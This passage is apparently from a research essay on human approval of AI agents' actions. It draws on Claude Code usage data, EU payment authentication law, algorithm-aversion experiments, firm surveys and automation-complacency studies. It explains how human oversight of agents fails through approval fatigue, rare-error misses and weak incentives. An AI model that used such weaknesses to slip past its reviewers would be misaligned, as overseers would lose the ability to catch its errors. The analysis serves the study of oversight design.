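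The example is based on the assumption that asking users less often would keep them attentive and stop them from switching the prompts off. The experience of Gusto, a payroll software company, gives this some support. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode to end the fatigue that was pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks altogether. This is one customer's experience, reported in a vendor's announcement, so it shows that the problem occurs but gives little indication of how often.

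Administrators can fix Claude Code's permission settings for a whole organisation, which stops employees from avoiding approval by changing the settings themselves. But employees may still approve prompts without reading them or use a different tool. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of managers reported unapproved AI tools in use at their companies. A legal mandate is harder to avoid because a firm risks a penalty if it removes the approval step. It can then save time only by approving faster or by keeping agents out of the work that the law covers.

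### Payments, where European law requires approval

Europe already has a large-scale legal requirement for people to approve individual transactions. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), UK and EU rules require banks and other payment providers to apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the approval is also tied to a specific amount and recipient, such as €40 to a railway company.

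Payment authentication mainly checks who is paying, while an agent's approval prompt requires the user to judge whether an action is a good idea. Authentication will therefore usually stop a thief with a stolen card number, but not a customer whom a fraudster has tricked into paying.

A joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) found that card payments with strong authentication were less prone to fraud than those without it. The effect was less clear for credit transfers, in which a customer sends money from a bank account. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because scams tricked them into making the payment themselves.

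The report also found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require authentication. Payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons, so authentication probably does not explain the whole difference. The EBA still concludes that the requirement has helped to reduce fraud since 2020. These findings are better evidence than any survey of AI executives that requiring approval can prevent harm, at least when the danger is the wrong person acting.

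The mandate's burden on honest customers is much harder to measure. The EBA's figures cover fraud, but they don't include honest customers who abandoned a purchase or failed the check because they had lost a phone or mistyped a code. Without those numbers, we can't calculate the right-hand side of the break-even formula.

The average fraud rate can make the authentication check look less worthwhile than it is. Fraud amounted to about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, or a tenth of a cent on a €50 purchase, which is far less than ten seconds of a customer's time is worth. But large, low-risk business transfers can pull that average down, and the rate is low partly because of authentication, since thieves who expect to fail the check may not try. The break-even formula leaves out this deterrent effect when it uses the fraud rate measured with the check in place. Approval prompts for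 agents might similarly discourage people who try to hijack an agent, but they would not deter the agent's own mistakes.

Legislators reduced the burden of authentication by exempting many routine payments. Under the EU's technical standards, a contactless payment of up to €50 can go through without authentication until the payments since the last check reach €150 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. The standards also exempt payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, recurring payments, and payments through secure corporate systems. Low-value contactless payments made up 79% of the card transactions without strong authentication in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*.

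These exemptions resemble a threshold for refunds and an "always allow" button, and they have similar weaknesses. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that card fraud often consists of repeated small transactions designed to avoid detection or exploit exemptions. European Business Magazine reports that criminals also exploit lists of trusted beneficiaries by pressuring victims. A shop that let its agent issue all refunds under $60 without approval could expect dishonest customers to start asking for $59. The limit of €150 or five payments is a useful safeguard because it brings back the check after a run of small payments. Few of the standing permissions that users write for coding agents expire this way.

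Authentication can remove much of the convenience of using an agent to shop. The EU AI Act does not list paying for purchases as a high-risk use, but payment law applies whether or not an agent is involved. The law firm Ashurst says that strong authentication will be necessary when an agent initiates a payment for someone or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant collect payments later. An agent that finds a €40 train ticket at 3 a.m. may therefore have to wait for its user to wake up, and the fare may be gone by then.

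A mandate could avoid some of these interruptions. The customer would authenticate once, and the merchant could then collect later payments within the agreed terms without asking again, which is more like approving a plan than approving each action. But this works only if the merchant, rather than the customer or the customer's agent, initiates the later payments. It would not easily suit an agent that chooses a different shop each week.

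Freshfields notes that payment providers also have to establish that an agent is legitimate and that its payments match the customer's instructions. Authentication solves only part of this problem, because a fingerprint shows that the customer approved a payment to a particular shop, but not that the agent chose the right item.

The rules may change before such agents become common. The EU's coming Payment Services Regulation will contain the requirements for strong authentication, according to PwC Legal (2026). Most of the European Banking Authority's detailed standards are due 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks EU and national authorities may eventually issue requirements specifically for payments by agents.

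In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for firms and technology providers in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. Firms must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation, a licence to do business that is separate from a customer's approval of a payment. The regulator also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

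Customers could set clear limits on an agent without approving every payment. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). If the framework lets customers delegate authority in advance, they might approve a monthly budget and a list of shops once, and the agent could then buy groceries without waiting for further approval. That would remove most of the delay, but customers would have fewer chances to stop a mistaken order before the money is spent.

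## Whether approval makes people willing to use agents

The delay from approval would be a small price to pay if people refused to use agents without it. The argument that approval increases use has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People avoid automated systems that they cannot correct.
2. Approval lets people correct an agent, because they can refuse an action before it takes effect.
3. Approval therefore makes people more willing to use agents.

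The EU's case for requiring human oversight by law includes a version of this argument. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine *In-Mind*, explains that the AI Act's human overseers are supposed to reduce risks, which should build trust and encourage people and organisations to adopt AI.

In experiments, people like having some control over an automated system, and they seem to like it even when that control does little to correct the system's mistakes.

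### Experiments on adjusting a forecast

The best-known experiments used a statistical forecasting model, not an agent that took actions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most had to choose between using their own predictions and the model's, knowing that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied whether people who chose the model could change its predictions. They then repeated the experiment online with 816 people and tighter limits on the changes.

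| What people could do if they chose the model | Chose it in the laboratory | Chose it online |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each prediction by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each prediction by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

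Overruling is the closest of these to refusing an agent's action, and it more than doubled the share of people who chose the model. But letting people adjust the model by 2 percentiles attracted almost as many of them as letting them adjust it by 10, even though a change of 2 can hardly fix a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. If approval prompts have the same appeal, a reviewer who catches almost nothing could increase adoption about as much as a careful one. In that case, showing that approval raises adoption would do little to show that it makes agents safer.

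In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten predictions using an assigned method and then choose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's predictions in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged from the start. Early control may therefore make people more comfortable giving it up later. However, the people who had been required to use the model unchanged had made no predictions of their own, so they had not found out how inaccurate theirs would have been.

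These experiments measured the appeal of control when it required no extra work. In the first two, people who chose the unchangeable model still had to enter their own predictions, so choosing it saved them no effort. Adjusting the model was also optional, whereas an approval requirement makes someone respond every time. The results are therefore better evidence for giving people the right to overrule an agent than for making them approve each action.

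Approval requirements could reduce total use of agents even if they attract more users. In the online experiment, the ability to adjust the model raised the share of people choosing it from 47% to 70%. An approval requirement with the same effect on agents would still reduce total use if it cut the work agents did per user by more than about a third (1 − 47 ÷ 70 ≈ 33%).

Sele and Chugunova (2024) found a much smaller effect in a later experiment, *Putting a human in the loop*. They gave the same forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, over half of them students at one technical university. Participants chose between an algorithm's predictions and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They picked the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the predictions as they were, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. A loss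 of about 10% in work per user would cancel a gain of this size.

The results probably differ because the experiments offered different alternatives. In the American experiments, people who chose a model they could not adjust gave up their own judgment. In the Swiss one, people who could not adjust the predictions were handing the decision to someone or something else whichever option they chose. Much of the larger effect may therefore come from a wish to stay involved rather than from distrust of machines. A supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues supports this. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, but it also raised the share who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%. Similarly, a manager who wants to approve an agent's refunds might also want to approve a new employee's.

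Control did not make the Swiss participants more accurate. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles when they could adjust the predictions and 17.4 when they couldn't, although they felt more confident in the adjusted ones. They changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't simply approving them all, but they changed the worst predictions slightly less often than the others (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts.

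In the American experiments, by contrast, people who could adjust the model did better than people who couldn't, because more of them used it. In the second round of the third experiment, the average error was 17.9 for people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles, 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. So giving people control can improve results by making them more willing to use a good system, even if their corrections add nothing.

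### Whether people avoid automated systems at all

The first premise is too broad. Earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that most people were happy to rely entirely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but became reluctant to use it after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers call this reluctance "algorithm aversion".

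Other researchers have found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people already rely on algorithms to recommend films, suggest partners and find flights. According to Sele and Chugunova, 88% of participants in one of Logg's experiments preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, though the algorithm was almost perfect. In a Radboud University study reported by AIhub (2023), more than 1,000 people considered scenarios about online dating and shares, and were quite willing to accept an algorithm's decisions as long as they expected to benefit.

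If people mostly become averse to algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, approval should matter less to a shop buying its first agent than to one whose agent has just refunded the wrong customer $900. The stakes probably matter too, because a bad forecast cost these participants a few dollars at most, while a coding agent can delete a project. Even the Swiss participants, who liked algorithms, wanted people to monitor the ones that make important decisions. When asked how often a human should do this, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average.

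### Fairness to the people affected

A firm might also want human approval because its customers or job applicants would object to a machine deciding alone. *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) tested this attitude on a random sample of the German population. The 3,930 people surveyed in July 2021 rated the fairness of hypothetical decisions by a bank, an employer, a prison system and an employment agency. Each person read one description from each setting.

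In one scenario, an agency uses a computer program when deciding which job seekers receive support. Some participants read that the program decided automatically, others that it gave a recommendation and an employee made the final decision, and others that an employee decided using information from the program but no recommendation. Participants then rated the process on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair".

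People rated a human's final decision based on a program's recommendation as fairer than a decision by the program alone, and about as fair as a mainly human one. On this evidence, an organisation could let software make recommendations without seeming less fair, provided an employee made the final decision. The preference for human involvement varied between settings. Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people thought humans were fairer than algorithms at hiring and evaluating staff, but saw no difference for assigning work and scheduling. An approval requirement may therefore reassure people about a hiring agent but have no effect on how they see an agent that books meeting rooms.

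People's opinions about fairness affect adoption only if they act on them. Bank customers who dislike an automated loan decision can go to another bank, which gives banks a reason to care, but job seekers usually can't choose another employment agency. The experiment measured opinions about the process, not whether anyone would change banks or whether a bank would buy more AI in response.

### How Claude Code users give up approval

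Claude Code requires manual approval by default, but Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

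Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. On this reading, approval works like a trial period in which a programmer checks the agent's commands for a few weeks, finds few problems and then lets it work alone. The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues fits this interpretation, since people who had been able to adjust the model were later more willing to use it unchanged.

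Anthropic's other explanation is that users are changing a default to suit themselves. Its engineers wrote in March 2026 that users approved 93% of prompts and that repeated clicking led to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. A programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands has some evidence that the agent is reliable, but also good reason to be tired of the prompts. The usage figures cannot separate these two motives.

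The gradual rise in use without approval is weaker evidence of growing trust than it seems. If each user switched approval off on the day they discovered how, some in their fifth session and others in their five-hundredth, average use without approval would still rise smoothly, even if nobody's trust had changed.

The figures may also reflect which users stay. Of 100 new users, 20 might always skip approval and 80 might never skip it. If 50 of the 80 got fed up with approving actions and stopped using the product, the share skipping approval would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Approval would then have driven people away. Anthropic could check this by following the same users over time and counting how many of each kind leave.

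Another possible explanation is that the agent improved while people were gaining experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may have given the agent more freedom because it made fewer mistakes, whether or not approving its actions had helped them notice the improvement.

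Still, not everyone dislikes approval. Even once users had reached 750 sessions, more than half of sessions kept some manual approval, though users could have switched it off with a single setting.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users replaced approval with careful monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that experienced users did not intervene much more often than new users. Their reasons for interrupting also varied. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped.

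Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. That is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement also includes much more than approval, and someone giving the agent instructions would be enough to count. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. These figures show that people are often involved in agents' work, but not that companies would use agents less without that involvement.

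A better test became possible in August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for many users. If people need to approve actions before they can trust an agent, those who joined just after the change should have turned approval prompts back on, or given up more often than those who joined just before it. If most people only put up with the prompts, the later group should have stayed and used the agent more. The comparison would not show what happens with no reviewer at all, because the automated reviewer may itself reassure people. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so the test could also include people who are not programmers.

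### What companies report

Surveys of firms cover a wider range of work than Claude Code, but they ask about different kinds of human checks. The main ones are KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), the survey behind Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, VentureBeat's July and August 2026 surveys (reported by Plumb), and the EY survey that EconoTimes covered in December. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who build agents. All five sources concern checks that firms mostly chose themselves, and none isolates the effect of a legal mandate.

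| Survey | Who took part | Human check | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 204 leaders at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Validating outputs, but not overseeing each action | A consulting and accounting firm |
| Dynatrace | 919 leaders responsible for agents | Verifying an agent's decisions | A seller of monitoring software |
| VentureBeat, reported by Plumb | 140 readers and panel members in August | Reviewing changes to live systems | A technology news outlet |
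| EY, reported by EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | Monitoring, detection and recovery | A consulting and accounting firm |
| Pan and colleagues | 306 practitioners, with 86 deployed systems, and 20 interviewed teams | Any human intervention after a number of steps | University and company researchers |

Organisations are using agents alongside human checks. In the KPMG survey, 53% of organisations had deployed agents, and 52% of leaders named human validation of outputs as their top approach to limiting the risks. KPMG explicitly excluded oversight of each action from this approach, so the most popular arrangement is closer to reviewing finished work than to answering approval prompts. Dynatrace's respondents reported that a person verified 69% of agents' decisions, and only 13% of respondents relied entirely on fully autonomous agents. Dynatrace did not report in its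 summary how much of that verification happened before a decision took effect.

The same surveys contain signs that human checks hold agents back. In the KPMG survey, 43% of leaders listed a lack of human oversight skills among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. Dynatrace found that 45% had trouble defining when an agent could act alone and when it needed approval. Such a firm might delay an agent because it hasn't settled the approval rule, even if a clear rule would reassure it.

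Employees who have to check an agent's work may also feel differently about it than the executives who buy it. Leaders surveyed by KPMG reported that a fifth of employees resisted agents, up from 5% a quarter earlier. The share citing extra workload or complexity as a cause rose from 28% to 51%. Checking agents' work could be part of that extra workload, but KPMG did not ask about it separately.

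VentureBeat's surveys come closest to showing a change in attitudes. Among organisations that use agents, the share expecting to keep human approval of changes to live systems for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the whole change, because among respondents with the final say, the share that allowed or planned to allow unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. However, both surveys relied on volunteers and had different respondents.

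VentureBeat also reported that 61% of organisations that test AI before release had, within the past year, seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers. This would fit the finding that aversion follows visible mistakes. Firms may have seen agents fail, become warier and kept approval as a condition of using them. But Plumb reports no evidence on what caused the change, or on whether the firms that had failures were the ones that kept approval.

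EY's results suggest that firms can get reassurance from controls other than approval. Only 6% of organisations had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents. In that group, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Organisations with these controls were also more likely to name savings of time or money as a leading benefit (64% compared with 39%). This isn't evidence that approval saves money, because the controls seem to make firms more willing to drop approval.

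Pan and colleagues give the best account of why firms keep people involved. Their study, conducted between April and November 2025, found that 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, based on answers about 60 systems. Developers said reliability was their biggest problem and that they handled it by limiting what agents could do. One team's agent recommended fixes for technical incidents, but engineers had to carry them out. Another team's agent could write bug reports but not change the live system. Customer-facing agents often needed human approval at critical steps.

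These developers apparently put unreliable agents to work because they could limit the damage, much as the argument for approval predicts. Delays also bothered them less than one might expect. Two-thirds of the 53 systems whose developers answered a question about speed could take minutes or longer to respond, and several teams said that their agents were still ten times as fast as people. But the study covered only agents that had reached customers or a pilot stage, so its results would not include a team that abandoned its agent because people had to check everything.

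Firms that change their approval rules could provide more direct evidence. Amazon reportedly introduced a sign-off rule for AI-assisted code changes in March 2026. To estimate its effect, researchers would need the number of AI-assisted changes per engineer before and after the rule, and the same figures for similar teams without one. A rise after March would not be enough to show that the rule increased use, because programmers everywhere were using more AI.

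Some firms, however, have moved away from having people approve each action. Garner Health made Claude Code's automated reviewer the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. A team at Adobe uses it for an agent that builds and checks web pages for more than 90 countries. The team gave up approving single actions, but engineers still review the finished code, which is similar to the arrangement that KPMG's respondents prefer. Anthropic chose both examples to promote the feature.

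### Why the surveys cannot show cause

Firms with more agents have more reason to set up controls, which can make controls look like a cause of adoption. Suppose 50 large firms have 40 agents each and 50 small firms have four each. Auditors persuade 40 of the large firms and ten of the small ones to require approval, and no firm changes its use of agents as a result. A survey would still find an average of about 33 agents at firms that require approval and about 11 at the rest.

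The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. KPMG and EY advise companies on AI, and Dynatrace sells software for monitoring it, so all three benefit if executives believe that controls help agents succeed. This can affect which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, even if their figures are accurate. The IBM and Vanson Bourne surveys on delay have the same weakness.

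Small samples also make it hard to see changes over time. KPMG's figure for agent deployment fell from 55% to 53% in a quarter, but even a random sample of 204 people would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so actual deployment could have risen or fallen noticeably.

A randomised trial could show whether approval increases adoption. A provider could offer a refund agent to several thousand shops that have never used one, and randomly assign each shop one of three versions:

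- an agent that needs approval for every refund
- an agent whose owner can switch approval on or off
- an agent that issues refunds alone, within a spending limit

The random assignment has to come before the shops decide whether to use the agent, because a trial among existing users would miss shops that had already turned it down for lack of an approval requirement. The provider would then count how many shops started using the agent, how many still used it six months later, how many refunds it handled and how much money it wrongly paid out.

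The version with compulsory approval would be closest to a legal mandate, since owners couldn't switch approval off. But a shop that disliked the rule could buy another company's agent, whereas a law would apply to every provider. A law might also reassure customers who had never heard of the provider's own policy.

Such a trial would not have to be very large. Suppose 30% of shops would adopt an agent that acts without approval. If requiring approval added 7 percentage points, as the ability to adjust predictions did in the Swiss experiment, the provider would need about 700 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it added 23 points, as in the American online experiment, about 70 per group would be enough. Large software companies routinely test product changes on far more customers than that.

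## Why people stop checking reliable machines

If a shop owner buys an AI agent to handle refunds because an employee will approve each one, the owner is relying on that employee to notice the bad ones. Psychologists studied this kind of monitoring long before AI agents existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and found that people often do it badly.

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. After approving 300 correct refunds, for example, an employee may stop opening the order records and miss the day the agent refunds the same kettle twice. People may also check and still follow the machine despite evidence that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. The employee opens the record, sees that the customer paid $60, and still approves a $90 refund, assuming the agent had a reason. More time per refund might help an employee who has stopped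 looking, but it would do little for one who sees the mismatch and trusts the agent.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation gives people the work they are worst at. Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave the operators to watch the machine. But when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour.

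Factories often tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval prompt also forces a response, and clicking "allow" takes even less thought than copying a number.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that a firm installed because it decides better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A recruiter who has not read the 600 applications can tell whether a hiring agent's shortlist looks sensible, but not whether it leaves out the best applicant.

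Checking also depends on skills that fade without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. Similarly, an employee who joins the shop after it starts using the agent may never have handled a disputed refund. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

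Requiring approval avoids one of these problems, because the agent waits even if the reviewer dozes off. But the reviewer still has to pay attention when answering.

### The cockpit experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

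After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. But when participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency seems to depend on having other work to do. A programmer who answers prompts between other tasks is in a worse position to catch failures than an employee whose only job is reviewing, though the sessions lasted only half an hour, too short to test how well that employee would do after several hours.

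Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both missed events and wrong advice in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the other instruments were always right.

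| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed (65%) | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The aid improved performance overall, so a firm that counted only total mistakes would call it a success. By subtraction, it led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If mistakes on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as mistakes on the others, the aid did more harm than good. This is a concern with agents, whose worst errors can do far more harm than the routine mistakes they prevent.

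On average, the students thought the aid announced events correctly 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Reviewers may likewise already believe that an agent makes mistakes, so telling them this may not make them check it.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

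### Warnings, second reviewers and accountability

Skitka's team then tried some obvious remedies on 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did telling students in training that they must check every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error helped a little. Students trained this way followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many events when the aid was silent.

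This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but even the students who knew about the bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The result for pairs is weaker evidence against the Act's two-person check for biometric identification, because the paired students worked side by side rather than separately, and one student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve.

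Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their own performance did better, but they may have been more careful people. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that people using a hiring tool did no better when reminded that they were responsible for the final decision.

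These participants did not risk a fine or a lawsuit, as reviewers under a legal mandate might. Still, the studies give little reason to assume that naming a responsible person is enough to keep that person checking.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer who is trying hard will miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

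In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) explains that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. They can also get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. All of this could easily happen to someone who has clicked "allow" 300 times in a row.

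Suppose one agent action in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who answers 100 prompts a day will see a harmful action about once every ten working days, and could be right 99.9% of the time by approving everything. People can be very bad at spotting something so rare. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduced detection by about as much as going from one in ten to one in 100.

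Breast screening is a useful comparison because the odds are similar. Three or four in every thousand women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Like an approval prompt, the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists, despite their years of training, and up to 95% for baggage screeners.

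However, a problem can be easier to spot in a prompt than in a cluttered picture if the prompt shows the relevant details. Anyone who looks at a $900 refund on a $60 order can see the problem, but a prompt that shows only a script's name doesn't reveal what the script will do. Firms can also make harmful actions more common among the prompts by filtering which actions go to the reviewer. If 0.1% of all actions are harmful, and a filter passes on only 5% of actions but includes 80% of the harmful ones, then 1.6% of the prompts will be harmful. The drawback is that no person sees the other 20% of harmful actions.

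Researchers have had little success in removing the effect. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets through the task, with feedback after each, reduced misses. But the benefit depended on how often that type of target appeared among the planted ones. A reviewer who practises on planted refund errors might get better at catching bad refunds but not at noticing that the agent has emailed the wrong customer.

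*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal monetary rewards for different targets improved people's detection of rare ones, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

### What it would cost to pay for attention

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, a business school, studied this as a problem of pay. Suppose that checking one decision properly takes $0.50 worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. If the reviewer earns a bonus for each error caught, checking is worth the effort only when:

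error rate × bonus ≥ cost of effort

The bonus must therefore be at least the cost of effort divided by the error rate. This comes to $50 when the agent is wrong 1% of the time ($0.50 ÷ 0.01), and $500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. If careful checking reveals only half the errors, the bonus has to double.

Large bonuses for catching errors can be affordable because the firm rarely pays them. At a 0.1% error rate, a $500 bonus costs an average of $0.50 per decision, the same as a $50 bonus at 1%. The cost becomes unmanageable when the firm can't tell a caught error from a decision that was right all along, and so pays for every correct result.

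| Agent's error rate | Bonus per error caught | Average cost of that bonus per decision | Payment per correct result, if the firm sees only results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $0.50 | $5 |
| 1% | $50 | $0.50 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 | $500 |

In the bottom row, a reviewer who approved everything would still collect $500 for each of 999 decisions out of 1,000. Checking all 1,000 would earn only one more payment, so the payment has to be very large to make checking worthwhile.

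*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain any level of effort grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the error rate. More elaborate pay schemes might slow that growth, but as long as pay depends only on the final output's accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as the AI improves. Spot checks that reward correct answers have the same weakness, because most of the answers they sample would have been correct anyway.

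Paying reviewers for the errors they catch avoids the steep rise in cost, but it encourages them to refuse doubtful actions in the hope of a bonus, so someone has to establish which refusals were right. It also doesn't work when the bonus is larger than the loss it prevents, since no shop would pay $500 to stop a mistaken $60 refund.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If a firm secretly puts errors into 5% of the decisions and pays the reviewer $10 for each one caught, every check earns an average of $0.50, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. With an agent, the firm must also make sure that a planted action has no effect if the reviewer approves it. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting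 it, which could be a problem for a firm that chose approval to build trust in its agent.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms facing the problem Bastani and Cachon analyze may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers engaged. If so, an approval requirement could make a better agent less attractive to buy. This prediction comes from a model that assumes people check only when it benefits them. Parasuraman's participants monitored well when monitoring was their only task, so giving reviewers fewer competing tasks may achieve some of what bonuses would.

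### Professionals who review AI advice

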